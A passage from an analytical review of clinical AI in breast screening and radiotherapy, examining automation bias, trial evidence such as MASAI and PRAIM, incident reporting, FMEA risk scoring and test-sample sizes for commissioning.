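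The software also changes which cases people practise on. Suppose a trainee would once have drawn 200 pairs of kidneys by hand in a year. If the software's outlines are good enough in 98% of patients, the trainee now draws four pairs, and these will tend to be difficult, such as joined kidneys or kidneys displaced by a tumour. Unless the department schedules manual practice, the trainee will face those cases without having learned on easy ones.

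## Screening programmes and incident reports

Breast screening is a good place to check whether automation bias harms patients outside experiments, because programmes record which women they recalled and cancer registries later show which of the others had cancer. Incident reports matter more in other imaging and radiotherapy services, few of which follow up their patients as completely.

### Computer-aided detection in the United States

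Between 1998 and 2002, seven of 43 mammography facilities in Colorado, New Hampshire and Washington State began using ImageChecker, the program used in the British experiments. Researchers linked the facilities' records to cancer registries and published the results in 2007.

| Seven facilities | Before the software | With the software |
|---|---|---|
| Mammograms leading to recall | 10.1% | 13.2% |
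| Biopsies per 1,000 mammograms | 14.7 | 17.6 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 |
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% |

Recalls and biopsies clearly rose, but the rise in sensitivity could be due to chance, because only 156 of the women screened with the software had cancer. Ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells still confined to the milk ducts, rose from 28% to 37% of detected cancers, and some of these cases would never have become dangerous.

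The extra recalls look like commission errors, but radiologists could have made them without trusting the software blindly. Software of this kind put 2,000 to 4,000 false marks on the mammograms of every 1,000 women, and the facilities recalled 31 more women per 1,000. Accepting about one false mark in 100 would be enough to explain the increase.

*Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) compared 495,818 digital mammograms that American radiologists read with detection software between 2003 and 2009 to 129,807 that they read without it. The detection rate was 4.1 cancers per 1,000 either way. Sensitivity was 85.3% with the software and 87.3% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Recalls did not rise this time, perhaps because radiologists had learned to dismiss its marks.

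The 107 radiologists who read mammograms both with and without the software had a sensitivity of 83.3% with it and 89.6% without it. Comparing radiologists with themselves removes differences in skill between radiologists, and the result fits the omission errors that reader experiments found. However, they read only 45,990 mammograms without the software, which would include roughly 230 cancers, so the gap amounts to about 14 cancers. Many used the software at one site but not at another, and the sites may have differed. Lehman and colleagues advise caution because this was a subgroup analysis.

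The software was already in routine use when these results appeared. The FDA had approved it in 1998, but radiologists used it for less than 5% of American screening mammograms in 2001. Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older people, began paying more for its use in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists used it for 74% of screening mammograms in Medicare patients. The early supporting studies had mostly measured whether the software could mark cancers on selected mammograms, which does not reliably show how radiologists will respond to the marks. Facilities earned the fee whether or not the software helped, and Lehman and colleagues put the national cost at over $400 million a year. The review *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging* describes another study, from 2011, that found more recalls and no gain in sensitivity.

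### The Swedish trial

The evidence for current AI is much better. The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,915 Swedish women to standard double reading or to reading with Transpara, a commercial product that scores each mammogram from 1 to 10. In the AI group, two radiologists read mammograms with a score of 10 and one radiologist read the rest. The software also marked suspicious areas.

*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that radiologists in the AI group found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the control group, and had 44% less reading to do. Sánchez reports that the recall rate among the first 80,033 women was 2.2% with AI and 2.0% without it.

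Interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds after a clear result, are a better measure of missed dangerous cancers than the detection rate, which can rise without fewer of them being missed. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The trial aimed to rule out an increase of more than 20% and narrowly did so, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more.

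Sensitivity was 80.5% in the AI group and 73.8% in the control group, with no difference in specificity. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus interval cancers, so it can rise when screening finds more slow-growing cancers, even if interval cancers stay the same. If the AI group had had the control group's interval cancer rate, its sensitivity would still have been about 78%.

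Screening found about 75 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the other extra cancers would presumably have been found at the next screening or later, or would never have caused symptoms. The European organisation's panel views the extra cancers favourably because most were small, invasive cancers that had not spread to the lymph nodes.

These results are strong evidence that this workflow did not cause a large net increase in missed cancers. But MASAI covered one screening round in one country, and AJMC (2026) notes that results could differ with less experienced radiologists and that AI's influence might change over time.

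### The German programme

In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) report on PRAIM, an observational study of 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites. Two radiologists read every mammogram, and each could choose whether to use AI software made by Vara, the company where Bunk and another of the researchers worked.

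The software tagged more than half the mammograms "normal" in the radiologists' worklist. It also had a "safety net" for the most suspicious ones. If a radiologist judged one of these to be clear, the software showed an alert that marked the suspicious area and prompted a second look. Eisemann and colleagues expected the mark to cause less automation bias because it appeared only after the first judgement. Radiologists saw 2,233 of these alerts and rejected more than half. The accepted alerts led to 204 cancer diagnoses.

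After adjustment, the detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without, and the recall rate was 37.4 per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without. More than half of the extra detections were ductal carcinoma in situ, and the rise in invasive cancers alone was not statistically significant.

The adjustment matters a great deal because, in the raw data, AI-supported radiologists recalled more women than the control group (44.5 per 1,000 compared with 38.4). Some radiologists had read the mammograms tagged normal in the AI viewer and then switched to their usual software for the rest, so the two groups contained different mixes of cases. The researchers had not foreseen this and changed their analysis to adjust for the AI's tag and for which radiologists read each mammogram. Several alternative analyses gave similar results, but MASAI's random assignment avoids the problem.

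PRAIM also provides rare evidence of how a "normal" tag might affect readers. Radiologists in the AI group found 20 cancers among 154,891 mammograms tagged normal, while those in the control group found 25 among 107,164. At the control group's rate, the AI group would have found about 36.

Paying less attention to tagged mammograms would produce this pattern, and readers did read them quickly, in a median of 16 seconds compared with 30 for mammograms without a tag or an alert. But the pattern is based on an unadjusted difference on the edge of statistical significance. Radiologists who noticed something odd on a tagged mammogram may also have opened it in the usual viewer, which had better tools, and so moved any cancer they found into the control group. The AI group also recalled slightly more of the women with a normal tag (12.3 per 1,000, compared with 10.8), which doesn't suggest that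 readers simply accepted the tag.

Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the tagged mammograms, detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group. That figure counts only cancers found at screening. The small number of such cancers among tagged mammograms could mean that the tag was nearly always right, or that readers and software missed the same cancers. Data on interval cancers could distinguish these explanations, but the 2025 results do not include them. The study also took place while radiologists were still learning to use the software, so it would not show a decline in checking that takes years to develop.

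### How an overall gain can hide missed cancers

A screening programme can find more cancers overall even if AI makes its readers worse at finding the cancers that the software misses. The table illustrates this with invented numbers for a programme in which there are 800 cancers among the women screened.

| | Cancers | Found without AI | Found with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software flags the cancer | 700 | 570 | 650 |
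| Software misses the cancer | 100 | 30 | 15 |
| Total | 800 | 600 | 665 |

Sensitivity rises from 75% to 83%, and most people would want such a programme to keep the AI. But 15 women whose cancers two unaided readers would have found now get a false all-clear. Better checking might catch their cancers while keeping the gain in sensitivity.

The software in these programmes misses many cancers. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* used Norwegian mammograms to test the version of Transpara used in MASAI. That version gave its top score of 10 to 87.1% of screen-detected cancers but only 45.0% of interval cancers. A newer version raised the share of screen-detected cancers to 93.5% but left the share of interval cancers almost unchanged. Google's software flagged 25% of interval cancers in the British data that Kelly and colleagues analysed.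 Under MASAI's rules, the mammograms of every woman whose cancer scored below 10 went to one reader instead of two.

To find out whether AI made readers worse on these cancers, researchers would need AI scores for both groups, including the control group, whose readers had not seen them. They could then compare the share of cancers that screening found among women with low scores in each group. They would have to include interval cancers, because otherwise they would not count a cancer that both the software and the reader missed. *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)*, a systematic review, includes six studies of AI error rates or accuracy, two of which counted only cancers found at screening.

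Some interval cancers were not visible at screening, so radiologists could not have missed them. In *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?* (Lång, Hofvind and colleagues, 2021), two experienced radiologists reviewed the earlier mammograms of 429 women with interval cancer and judged whether each showed a missed cancer, minimal signs or nothing. Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) classed 37 of 119 cases (31%) as potentially missed in a similar Swiss review, *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*.

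Even a trial as large as MASAI would have few relevant cases. Its AI group had about 82 interval cancers. If 55% scored below 10, as in Norway, and 31% of those were visible, only about 14 women had a visible cancer that both the software and the radiologist missed. Women with low scores also lost their second reader, and the remaining reader may have known the score was low, so the comparison would not separate these two effects. PRAIM kept both readers, so it could isolate the effect of the tag better, but its groups were not randomised.

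Another workflow avoids automation bias at the reading stage. In the Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD, AI acted as an independent third reader, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. The radiologists did not see the AI's results, so a low score could not reassure them. Mammograms with a high score went to the consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had suspected anything. This design gives up the saving in reading time that attracts many programmes to AI.

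Overall results can hide distributional shift in the same way. PRAIM included mammography machines from five makers, and a serious drop in performance on one maker's machines, like the one on the Swiss Philips machine, might barely change the average. Vara also monitored its software's output during the study and updated the models three times. A service without such monitoring can't assume it would get the same results.

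### What incident systems collect

No trial on the scale of MASAI has followed radiotherapy patients to see whether errors in AI outlines harmed them. Incident reporting systems might at least show what kinds of harm occur.

| System | Who reports | What they report |
|---|---|---|
| MAUDE, the FDA's device database | Manufacturers and hospitals, by law; clinicians and patients, voluntarily | Deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions linked to a device |
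| RO-ILS, run by US professional societies | Member radiotherapy departments, voluntarily | Radiotherapy errors and near misses |
| SAFRON, run by the International Atomic Energy Agency | Radiotherapy departments in any country, voluntarily | Radiotherapy errors and near misses |
| UK statutory notifications | Imaging and radiotherapy departments, by law | Significant accidental or unintended radiation exposures |
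| UK voluntary radiotherapy reports | Radiotherapy departments | Errors and near misses, including minor ones |

None of these systems is a natural place to report a cancer that AI and a radiologist both missed on a mammogram. RO-ILS and SAFRON cover only radiotherapy. The UK notifications concern radiation exposure, and the woman received the exposure that staff intended. MAUDE could accept the case, but someone would first have to decide that the device had contributed to a serious injury or had malfunctioned. A product known to find 90% of cancers has arguably not malfunctioned when it misses one.

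Radiotherapy incident reporting systems are better suited to recording contouring errors, though they too will miss many. When a dosimetrist corrects a bad outline, this normally counts as editing, and nobody files a report. If nobody corrects it, there may be no sign of the error. An error is most likely to be reported when it gets past one check and a later one stops it, or when the resulting dose is so wrong that someone notices.

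### Faults that someone noticed

Audits and research studies have documented several AI faults in enough detail to show what caused them, how people found them and what happened to the patients.

| Fault | Cause | How it came to light | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the lower oesophagus outlined in five of 11 patients, London | Contouring software | Audit of software outlines against approved ones | Corrected by staff or of no clinical effect |
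| Wrong model run for a brain patient, London | Staff error | The same audit | Corrected by staff or of no clinical effect |
| AI recall rate two to three times higher, Scotland | Upgrade of the mammography machines | Monthly recall rates for each machine | None, because the AI ran on past examinations |
| 12 of 33 cancers missed on one machine, Switzerland | Low AI scores on that machine's images | Comparison of three machines | None, because radiologists had already found the cancers |
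| 20 cancers tagged "normal", Germany | AI error | Radiologists suspected cancer despite the tag | Women recalled and diagnosed |

This list is not evidence that AI faults rarely harm patients, because it includes only errors that staff found during their work or that researchers could check against something independent of the AI. Like a correction log, the German count of 20 leaves out any visible cancers that radiologists dismissed because of the tag.

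The two London cases also show that an incident report can omit the cause of an error. A report that recorded only "incorrect outline" would not distinguish them. The software failed in the first case, which calls for a repair by the manufacturer. In the second, it may have worked as designed on a patient for whom nobody should have used it, which calls for a change in how staff select the model.

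### Why reports give no rates

Incident databases do not normally record how many patients the software processed, so they cannot alone provide an incident rate. Ten reports about one product and two about another could mean that the first is worse, or that five times as many hospitals use it.

The number of reports also depends on how many incidents people recognise, trace to AI and decide to report. The table shows two invented departments with the same number of serious AI errors.

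| | Department A | Department B |
|---|---|---|
| Serious AI errors that staff accepted | 100 | 100 |
| Later recognised as errors | 20 | 60 |
| Traced to the AI | 5 | 45 |
| Reported | 1 | 30 |

Department B is the better place to be treated because it finds its errors and can learn from them, even though its reports make it look 30 times as dangerous. A rise in reports after a department trains its staff or starts an audit may therefore be a good sign.

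Recognising an AI error is the hardest step in reporting it, because automation bias makes the radiologist less likely to notice it. Suppose software leaves a faint cancer unmarked and the radiologist passes the mammogram as clear. Eighteen months later, the woman finds a lump. If anyone reviews the old mammogram, they may conclude that the radiologist missed a subtle cancer, as radiologists did long before AI. The report carries the radiologist's name, and the software left no mark on the image to raise suspicion. To attribute the error to AI, a reviewer would need the software's original score and some idea of what the radiologist would have decided without the software. That decision can't be known for a single patient, so the effect of AI can only be found by comparing many readings with and without it.

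In radiotherapy, the consequences may take even longer to appear. If an outline leaves out part of the heart and the patient develops heart disease ten years later, doctors will probably blame smoking, age or the expected side effects of treatment. The plan on file will show an acceptable heart dose because it was based on the same faulty outline. If an outline leaves out part of the tumour and the cancer returns there, the cancer may appear to have resisted treatment. To discover the error, someone would have to outline the original scan again and recalculate the dose. Even then, the department may have saved only the approved outline, with no record of whether a person or the software drew it.

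A department might point out that it has used AI on 300 patients with no reported incidents. If staff recognised and reported every serious error, this record would make a true error rate above about 1% unlikely. If they recognised and reported only one in ten, the true rate could be as high as about 10%, or 30 patients.

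## Failure mode and effects analysis of automated radiotherapy

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) lets a department assess the risks of a newly bought automated planning tool before there are any incident reports. Staff work out what might go wrong, how much harm would follow and who would notice, then turn their answers into scores. Several radiotherapy teams have applied FMEA to automated workflows.

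### How a team scores a failure

The method came to radiotherapy from other industries. Huq, Fraass and colleagues (2016) recommended it in *The report of Task Group 100 of the AAPM*, on behalf of the American Association of Physicists in Medicine. Medical physicists had long concentrated on whether each machine performed within set limits, but analyses of incidents had found flaws in the overall treatment process far more often than isolated faults in equipment or dose calculation.

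A team of doctors, physicists, radiographers and other staff maps the process step by step. For each step, they list the ways it could fail and the causes and effects of each failure. They then score each failure from 1 to 10 for occurrence, severity and difficulty of detection, and multiply the three scores to get a risk priority number. They start with the failures that have the highest numbers, look for ways to prevent them or catch them sooner, and score them again.

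*Pro-active risk analysis of an in-house developed deep learning based autoplanning tool* (Vandewinckele, Benazzouz and colleagues, 2024) gives the Task Group's scale as follows.

| Score | Failure occurs in up to | Severity | Checks miss up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% of patients | No effect | 0.01% of failures |
| 2 | 0.02% | Inconvenience | 0.2% |
| 3 | 0.05% | Inconvenience | 0.5% |
| 4 | 0.1% | Minor dose error | 1% |
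| 5 | 0.2% | Limited toxicity or tumour underdose | 2% |
| 6 | 0.5% | Limited toxicity or tumour underdose | 5% |
| 7 | 1% | Serious toxicity or tumour underdose | 10% |
| 8 | 2% | Serious toxicity or tumour underdose | 20% |
| 9 | 5% | Very serious toxicity or tumour underdose | 50% |
| 10 | 100% | Catastrophic | 100% |

In a hypothetical case, software outlines an organ wrongly and the reviewer accepts the outline. The team scores this failure 3 for occurrence, 8 for severity and 7 for difficulty of detection, so its risk score is 3 × 8 × 7 = 168. They then add an independent check: a second program outlines the organ and flags any large disagreement. If they lower the difficulty of detection score to 3, the risk score falls to 3 × 8 × 3 = 72.

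By the Task Group's scale, the check would cut the proportion of patients treated on such an outline by 95%, from as many as 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 400,000, but it would lower the risk score by only 57%.

Huq and colleagues warned departments not to copy the sample analysis in their report, because clinics work so differently. They also advised against suddenly dropping existing checks that rank low in a new analysis.

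### Eight centres and an imaginary workflow

In *Multicentre prospective risk analysis of a fully automated radiotherapy workflow* (De Kerf, Barragán-Montero et al., 2025), eight European centres scored the risks of a hypothetical workflow. An oncologist would assign the patient to it and staff would take a planning CT. Software would then draw every outline and make the plan, with no human review until an oncologist and a physicist checked the result at the end. The study left out automated checks, partly because no guidelines for them existed.

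Each centre's team included at least one oncologist, one radiographer and two physicists. All eight centres already used auto-contouring for organs at risk, and seven had experience of automatic planning.

Some centres tended to give higher scores than others, so the researchers divided each occurrence, severity and detection score by the highest score the centre had given in that category. They then multiplied the three results to get a number between 0 and 1. A failure scored at 60% of a centre's maximum for occurrence, 90% for severity and 85% for detection would get 0.46. The table shows how the centres scored the worst failure in each step.

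| Step | Average of the eight centres | Standard deviation between centres |
|---|---|---|
| Manual review | 0.46 | 0.17 |
| Auto-contouring | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| Automatic planning | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| Planning CT | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Assigning the patient to the workflow | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Software that runs the steps in order | 0.07 | 0.07 |

With so few centres and such varied results, the difference between manual review and auto-contouring is not meaningful. The gap between these two steps and the others is more convincing.

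Inadequate review of the plan and the outlines ranked highest among individual failures, because the centres thought it both severe and hard to detect. They rated treating the wrong patient as extremely severe but rare and easy to notice. They thought staff would assign unsuitable protocols fairly often, but that someone would spot the mistake.

De Kerf and colleagues conclude that the centres worried more about how people deal with automation than about the automation itself. The risk scores only partly support this. The centres gave low scores to the software that passes data from step to step, but they scored auto-contouring almost as high as manual review. The highest-risk cause of failure was AI models' limited ability to handle unfamiliar data, which is the problem of distributional shift.

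The design of the exercise also raised the score for manual review. Manual review was the last check before treatment, so a failure there was hard to detect. The centres might have ranked the steps differently if the workflow had included automated checks.

In written comments, the centres warned that staff who take less part in contouring would find it harder to detect and correct subtle but important errors. They raised the same worry about recognising a poor treatment plan. De Kerf and colleagues were most concerned about "mid-level" errors, because large errors are easy for reviewers to see and small ones do little harm. The comments on skill loss come from people who know the work well, but they are predictions about a workflow nobody had used.

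Automation can also reduce failures. *Safety and efficiency of a fully automatic workflow for auto-segmentation* compares manual and automatic ways of running three commercial contouring products. The automatic workflow reduced eight failure modes, seven of which had severity scores of at least 7.

### Scores before and after safety measures

In *A risk assessment of automated treatment planning and recommendations for clinical deployment*, Kisling, Johnson and colleagues (2019) assessed the Radiation Planning Assistant, which their group at MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston was developing for clinics around the world, including those with few resources. Three physicists scored 113 causes of failure in planning a simple four-beam treatment for cervical cancer, first without and then with a set of extra checks.

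Some of those checks were automatic. A second algorithm repeated certain steps and flagged any disagreement, and the software compared settings such as field size with expected values. Other checks guided staff through points they should verify themselves.

| Failure (occurrence × severity × detection) | Without the checks | With the checks |
|---|---|---|
| Beams centred on the wrong point because of other markers on the scan | 7 × 9 × 8 = 504 | 7 × 9 × 5 = 315 |
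| Edges of the beam in the wrong place | 10 × 7 × 6 = 420 | 10 × 7 × 4 = 280 |
| Physician does not review the plan thoroughly | 3 × 10 × 10 = 300 | 3 × 10 × 10 = 300 |
| Prescription left at the default value by mistake | 4 × 9 × 7 = 252 | 4 × 9 × 7 = 252 |
| Average of all causes | 91 | 68 |

The number of causes scoring 200 or more fell from 15 to 7. But the checks did not address careless physician review, which rose from fourth to second in the ranking as other causes' scores fell.

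The physicists judged each check to be very, moderately or somewhat effective and assumed that 20%, 50% or 80% of failures, respectively, would get past it, without measuring how many the checks caught. The lower scores follow directly from those assumptions. The occurrence scores for algorithm errors have a firmer basis because the group had tested the tool on about 500 CT scans, although most of the listed failures never appeared in that testing.

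A larger team later analysed the tool over twenty 90-minute meetings. Nealon, Balter and colleagues (2021), in *Curbing the Errors From Automated Tools Based On An FMEA*, reported 290 possible failures, 126 of them specific to the automated workflow. Automation bias, operator errors and software errors caused the ten highest-scoring failures. According to *Clinical adoption of deep learning target auto-segmentation for radiation therapy*, the largest group of failures in the team's full analysis, published in 2022, concerned editing, reviewing and uploading contours.

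To address the 21 failures that scored above 125, the team removed unnecessary data entry from the interface and changed the training to stress reviewing the output. When they scored the failures again, the average across all failures had fallen from 56.3 to 33.7 and the maximum from 486 to 288.

Removing a data field prevents anyone from filling it in wrongly, so a lower score for that failure is credible. The training's benefit is more doubtful, because general warnings seem to do little to reduce automation bias.

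### A breast planning tool trained on 101 plans

Vandewinckele and colleagues analysed a tool their group in Leuven had built to plan treatment of the right breast. A neural network proposes the shape and strength of the beams, and a dosimetrist then refines the plan. The team listed 39 failures specific to this workflow and rated 33 acceptable, five tolerable and one not acceptable.

Four of the six failures that needed attention involved settings a dosimetrist had to enter or switch on by hand. The one unacceptable failure was forgetting to switch on two options for optimising the plan. The team expected such slips to be more likely because the department would use the tool for only about 30 patients a year. They proposed pop-up reminders for three of the settings and a script to enter the prescription automatically.

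Another of the six failures was a bad prediction for a patient outside the range of the training data, such as someone with unusually large breasts. The team put the chance at 1%, partly because the training set had about 100 patients. They included changes in CT scanner specifications in the same failure. The estimate may be reasonable for unusual patients, who arrive one at a time, but a new scanner could put every patient outside the training range at once.

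As a safeguard, they designed an automatic report that compares each patient's organ volumes, tissue brightness on CT and organ positions with those of the training patients. They estimated that it would lower the detection score from 8.17 to 3.51 and thus the risk score from 229 to 98. These figures are forecasts too, because the team had not yet fully implemented the measures.

### Testing the scores

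Huq and colleagues described the method as "more rigorous, although still subjective". For example, in the systematic review *Failure modes and effects analysis for clinical implementation of online adaptive radiotherapy*, two of the 11 papers were missing scores, so one researcher assigned them and a second reviewed them.

In *Hazard testing to reduce risk in the development of automated planning tools*, Nealon, Douglas and colleagues (2023) compared some of the detection scores with what people did. They planted errors from the FMEA of the Houston tool in mock cases. They told participants that the study was testing how easy the system was to use, and did not mention that the cases might contain errors.

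One error was the wrong choice of lymph nodes to treat in a patient with head and neck cancer. Its score for difficulty of detection in the FMEA was 2, which means checks should miss at most 0.2% of such errors, but two of the first four residents missed it. A detection score of 9, for errors that people miss half the time, would have raised its risk score from 40 to 180, well above the threshold for action. The researchers then rearranged the information on the screen, and five new residents found every error.

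Another error was a tumour outline with ten slices missing. Its detection score of 5 implies that checks miss at most 2% of such errors, but every physicist missed it after a software bug forced the researchers to restart this part of the test.

The groups were very small, and each test covered only one step, whereas a detection score should account for every check before treatment. Even so, the team's estimates look far too optimistic for these steps. The researchers decided to rely on the oncologist's final review to check the contours and not to count the physicists' approval. That decision puts more weight on the kind of review that most worried De Kerf's centres.

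One radiation therapist in the test pointed out aloud every error on the CT scans, then approved all the scans because of distractions in the room. An FMEA limited to whether someone would notice an error misses this kind of failure.

Experience also changes the list of failures. *Re-evaluation of the prospective risk analysis* (Wegener, Käthner and colleagues, 2024) repeated an FMEA at a hospital in Würzburg after a year of AI-driven online adaptive radiotherapy. Staff had logged 126 irregularities, 66 of them in adaptive treatments. The most common was an inadequate target volume proposed by the software, recorded 24 times in a year with 400 adaptive sessions. Incorrect target volumes from the software had not been among the 20 highest risks in the first analysis, but ranked 19th in the second.

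The team had foreseen many of the problems, but not, for example, that a target that just fit the machine's treatment field on the planning scan might no longer fit when the patient lay slightly differently. Two of the six highest risks in the new ranking came from steps the department had added to improve the workflow. Like other correction logs, this one could miss problems because staff could record only what they noticed.

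The update took about 100 hours of staff time for meetings and scoring, and roughly the same for preparation. In *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, Gilmore and Rowbottom (2021) compared the failures they had listed for lung radiotherapy with two years of local incident reports, which a department already has.

The discussion during an FMEA may be more useful than the scores it produces. *Safety in MR-enhanced daily adaptive SBRT Radiotherapy*, which describes the use of FMEA for a new adaptive workflow, argues that no method is perfect and that doing some risk analysis matters more than which method is used. Colleagues who had not helped design the workflow brought a fresh view of it.

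### Why the product of three ranks can mislead

Even perfectly accurate scores could rank failures in the wrong order. A step from 3 to 4 on the occurrence scale doubles the number of patients affected, while a step from 8 to 9 multiplies it by 2.5. The detection scale rises by different amounts from the occurrence scale. Severity has no unit, so scoring serious toxicity at 8 and a minor dose error at 4 doesn't mean that the toxicity is exactly twice as bad.

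Take two invented failures with the same severity and assume that both reach the limits on the scale.

| | Occurrence | Severity | Detection | Risk score | Patients treated with the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure A | 9 (5%) | 8 | 2 (0.2% missed) | 144 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Failure B | 4 (0.1%) | 8 | 5 (2% missed) | 160 | 1 in 50,000 |

A team that worked down the list would deal with failure B first, though failure A harms five times as many patients.

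The risk score can also understate what a check achieves. In Houston, the new checks reduced the detection score for misplaced beam edges from 6 to 4. Staff would then miss up to 1% of these errors instead of 5%, but the risk score fell by only a third. A threshold such as 125 therefore does not correspond to any fixed level of harm.

De Kerf and colleagues adjusted for high- and low-scoring centres, so a centre that thought the whole workflow dangerous could end up with the same figures as one that thought it safe. They acknowledge that their results cannot show the absolute risk.

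If a team has frequency estimates, it can multiply the percentages instead of the ranks and report the expected number of affected patients separately for each severity level. The percentages may still be guesses, but multiplying them at least ranks failures A and B correctly.

### Failures that occur together

An FMEA table normally has one failure per row. In the row for a bad outline, analysts assume that staff review it as usual, and in the row for a careless review, they assume that the software makes its usual number of errors. Neither row covers a scanner upgrade that increases the software's errors after a year of good results has made reviewers less careful.

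The Leuven team's new detection score assumes that missing a bad prediction and overlooking the new report are independent. Their original score of 8.17 corresponds to missing about 25% of bad predictions, and they estimated a 3% chance that the dosimetrist would overlook the report. Multiplying the two gives 0.75%, which converts back to their new score of 3.51. But a dosimetrist who trusts the tool too much to question a bad plan is probably also the most likely to skip the report. If such a person overlooked it 30% of the time, the share missed would be 7.5%, ten times the team's estimate.

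Fault tree analysis, which Huq and colleagues recommend alongside FMEA, can represent combinations of failures. The team starts with the harm, such as a patient treated on a wrong outline, and works back to its causes. An "or" gate joins causes that are each enough to produce the next event, and an "and" gate joins events that must all happen. In this example, an "and" gate joins three events: the software draws the outline wrongly, the dosimetrist misses the error and the oncologist misses it too.

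Suppose the software is wrong in 1% of patients, and the dosimetrist and the oncologist would each miss 10% of the errors. If their misses are independent, an error gets past both in 1 patient in 10,000. If the oncologist instead misses half of the errors that the dosimetrist missed, because the same plausible outline has influenced both, the result is 1 in 2,000. An ordinary fault tree gives the first figure unless the team adds the dependence.

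*Development and clinical implementation of a digital system for risk assessments* (Kornek, Menichelli and colleagues, 2023) describes software that displays the same set of failures either as a table or as fault trees, so building a tree need not mean starting again.

System theoretic process analysis (STPA), which researchers have already used on radiotherapy workflows, begins with the actions that people and machines take to control a process. Analysts ask when each action would be unsafe and why it might have seemed right at the time. For instance, an oncologist might approve a wrong contour because it looks neat, a colleague has already approved it, or the dose graph is based on the same contour. STPA suits automation bias well because analysts can analyse the software's error together with the reviewer's failure to catch it. It does not by itself estimate how often both occur.

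A planted-error test with two reviewers in sequence could supply that figure. The department would pass the dosimetrist's edited outlines to the oncologist as usual and count how many of the remaining errors the oncologist caught. Teams could then use that measured share in the fault tree instead of the 10% they would have guessed for an independent check.

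## Commissioning, checking, monitoring and legal duties in clinical departments

A department uses a risk analysis to identify what could go wrong with an AI tool. Staff then have to test the tool on local patients, check its output, watch for changes and, if necessary, switch it off. The table describes this work for two tools, an auto-contouring product in a radiotherapy department and software that scores mammograms in a breast screening service.

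| Stage | Auto-contouring tool | Mammography tool | Medical physics expert, for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Oncologists and dosimetrists list the structures they need | A radiologist requests the tool and a governance group decides | Asks the manufacturer which scanners, protocols and patients the training images came from |
| Commissioning | Oncologists and dosimetrists judge outlines of local patients | Radiologists compare scores with known results | Designs the tests, calculates effects on dose and examines each machine's results separately |
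| Daily use | A dosimetrist edits the outlines and an oncologist approves them | Radiologists read the mammograms and decide on recalls | Warns colleagues before a scanner, protocol or software version changes |
| Monitoring | The lead dosimetrist collects edits and faults | The screening office counts flags and recalls | Reruns the test library and looks for the cause of any change |
| Suspension | The lead oncologist or the physicist stops the tool | The lead radiologist or the physicist stops the tool | Runs the tests that the tool must pass before it returns |

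Hospitals may differ in how they divide the work of commissioning, checking and monitoring AI. For imaging, the newest guidance is the American College of Radiology's *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, approved by its council in May 2026. It calls for a governance group that includes at least one imaging physician, keeps minutes and maintains a list of every AI tool in use. A member who has requested a tool should take no part in deciding on it.

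The College expects medical physicists to check that the software receives suitable images and to work out how a new protocol or machine might affect the software. The guidance does not cover AI that scanners use to acquire or reconstruct images, although such AI can change the images that detection software receives.

Physicists normally test a scanner with a phantom, an object of known size and density. However, *Validation of Synthetic Megavoltage Computed Tomography (MVCT) for Dose Calculation* warns that AI software trained mainly on patients may fail on a phantom that doesn't resemble a body. That failure might not predict how the software performs on patients, so the physicist needs to test it on real patient scans with reliable reference answers.

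### What 20 test cases can miss

The Royal College of Radiologists wants each radiotherapy department to test auto-contouring on at least 20 local cases per clinical protocol. It is unclear whether this number is a strict requirement, because the guidance uses the word "ideally" in one place and lists the 20 cases as mandatory in another. Staff compare the software's outlines with reference outlines, which can be clinical outlines that at least two clinicians have checked independently. They measure overlap, distance and volume, inspect the outlines by eye, and calculate how any differences would change the dose.

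Hurkmans, Bibault and colleagues (2024), in *A joint ESTRO and AAPM guideline for development, clinical validation and reporting*, set out 19 statements on AI in radiotherapy and graded each "recommended" or "highly recommended". According to the paper on synthetic CT, quality assurance is "highly recommended" before clinical use and again after an upgrade, but the field has no well-established standard procedure for either.

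If a failure affects a share p of patients, the chance that it appears in none of n random cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a failure that affects 2% of patients and a sample of 20 cases, this is 0.98²⁰, or 67%.

| Patients affected | Chance that 20 random cases contain no failure | Cases needed for a 95% chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 29 |
| 5% | 36% | 59 |
| 2% | 67% | 149 |
| 1% | 82% | 299 |
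| 0.5% | 90% | 598 |

A department that sees no failures in 20 cases can be fairly confident only that the true failure rate is below about 14%, assuming staff would recognise a failure if they saw one.

Choosing difficult cases helps find failures much more than adding a few random ones. Imagine that 5% of a department's patients have metal hips and the software fails in 40% of them, or 2% of all patients. A test on 20 random patients would have a 33% chance of revealing the problem, compared with 92% for a test on five patients with metal hips. The College suggests including patients who are very large or very small or have had surgery, as well as scans with metalwork or artefacts and scans without contrast dye. The department can't estimate the overall failure rate from such a sample, so it needs random cases too.

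The results determine the scope of use. For example, a department might approve the tool for the bladder, rectum and femoral heads in adults lying on their backs, on CT with slices of 3 mm or less, and exclude patients with metal hips. The department should also state which treatment protocols and doses the scope covers.

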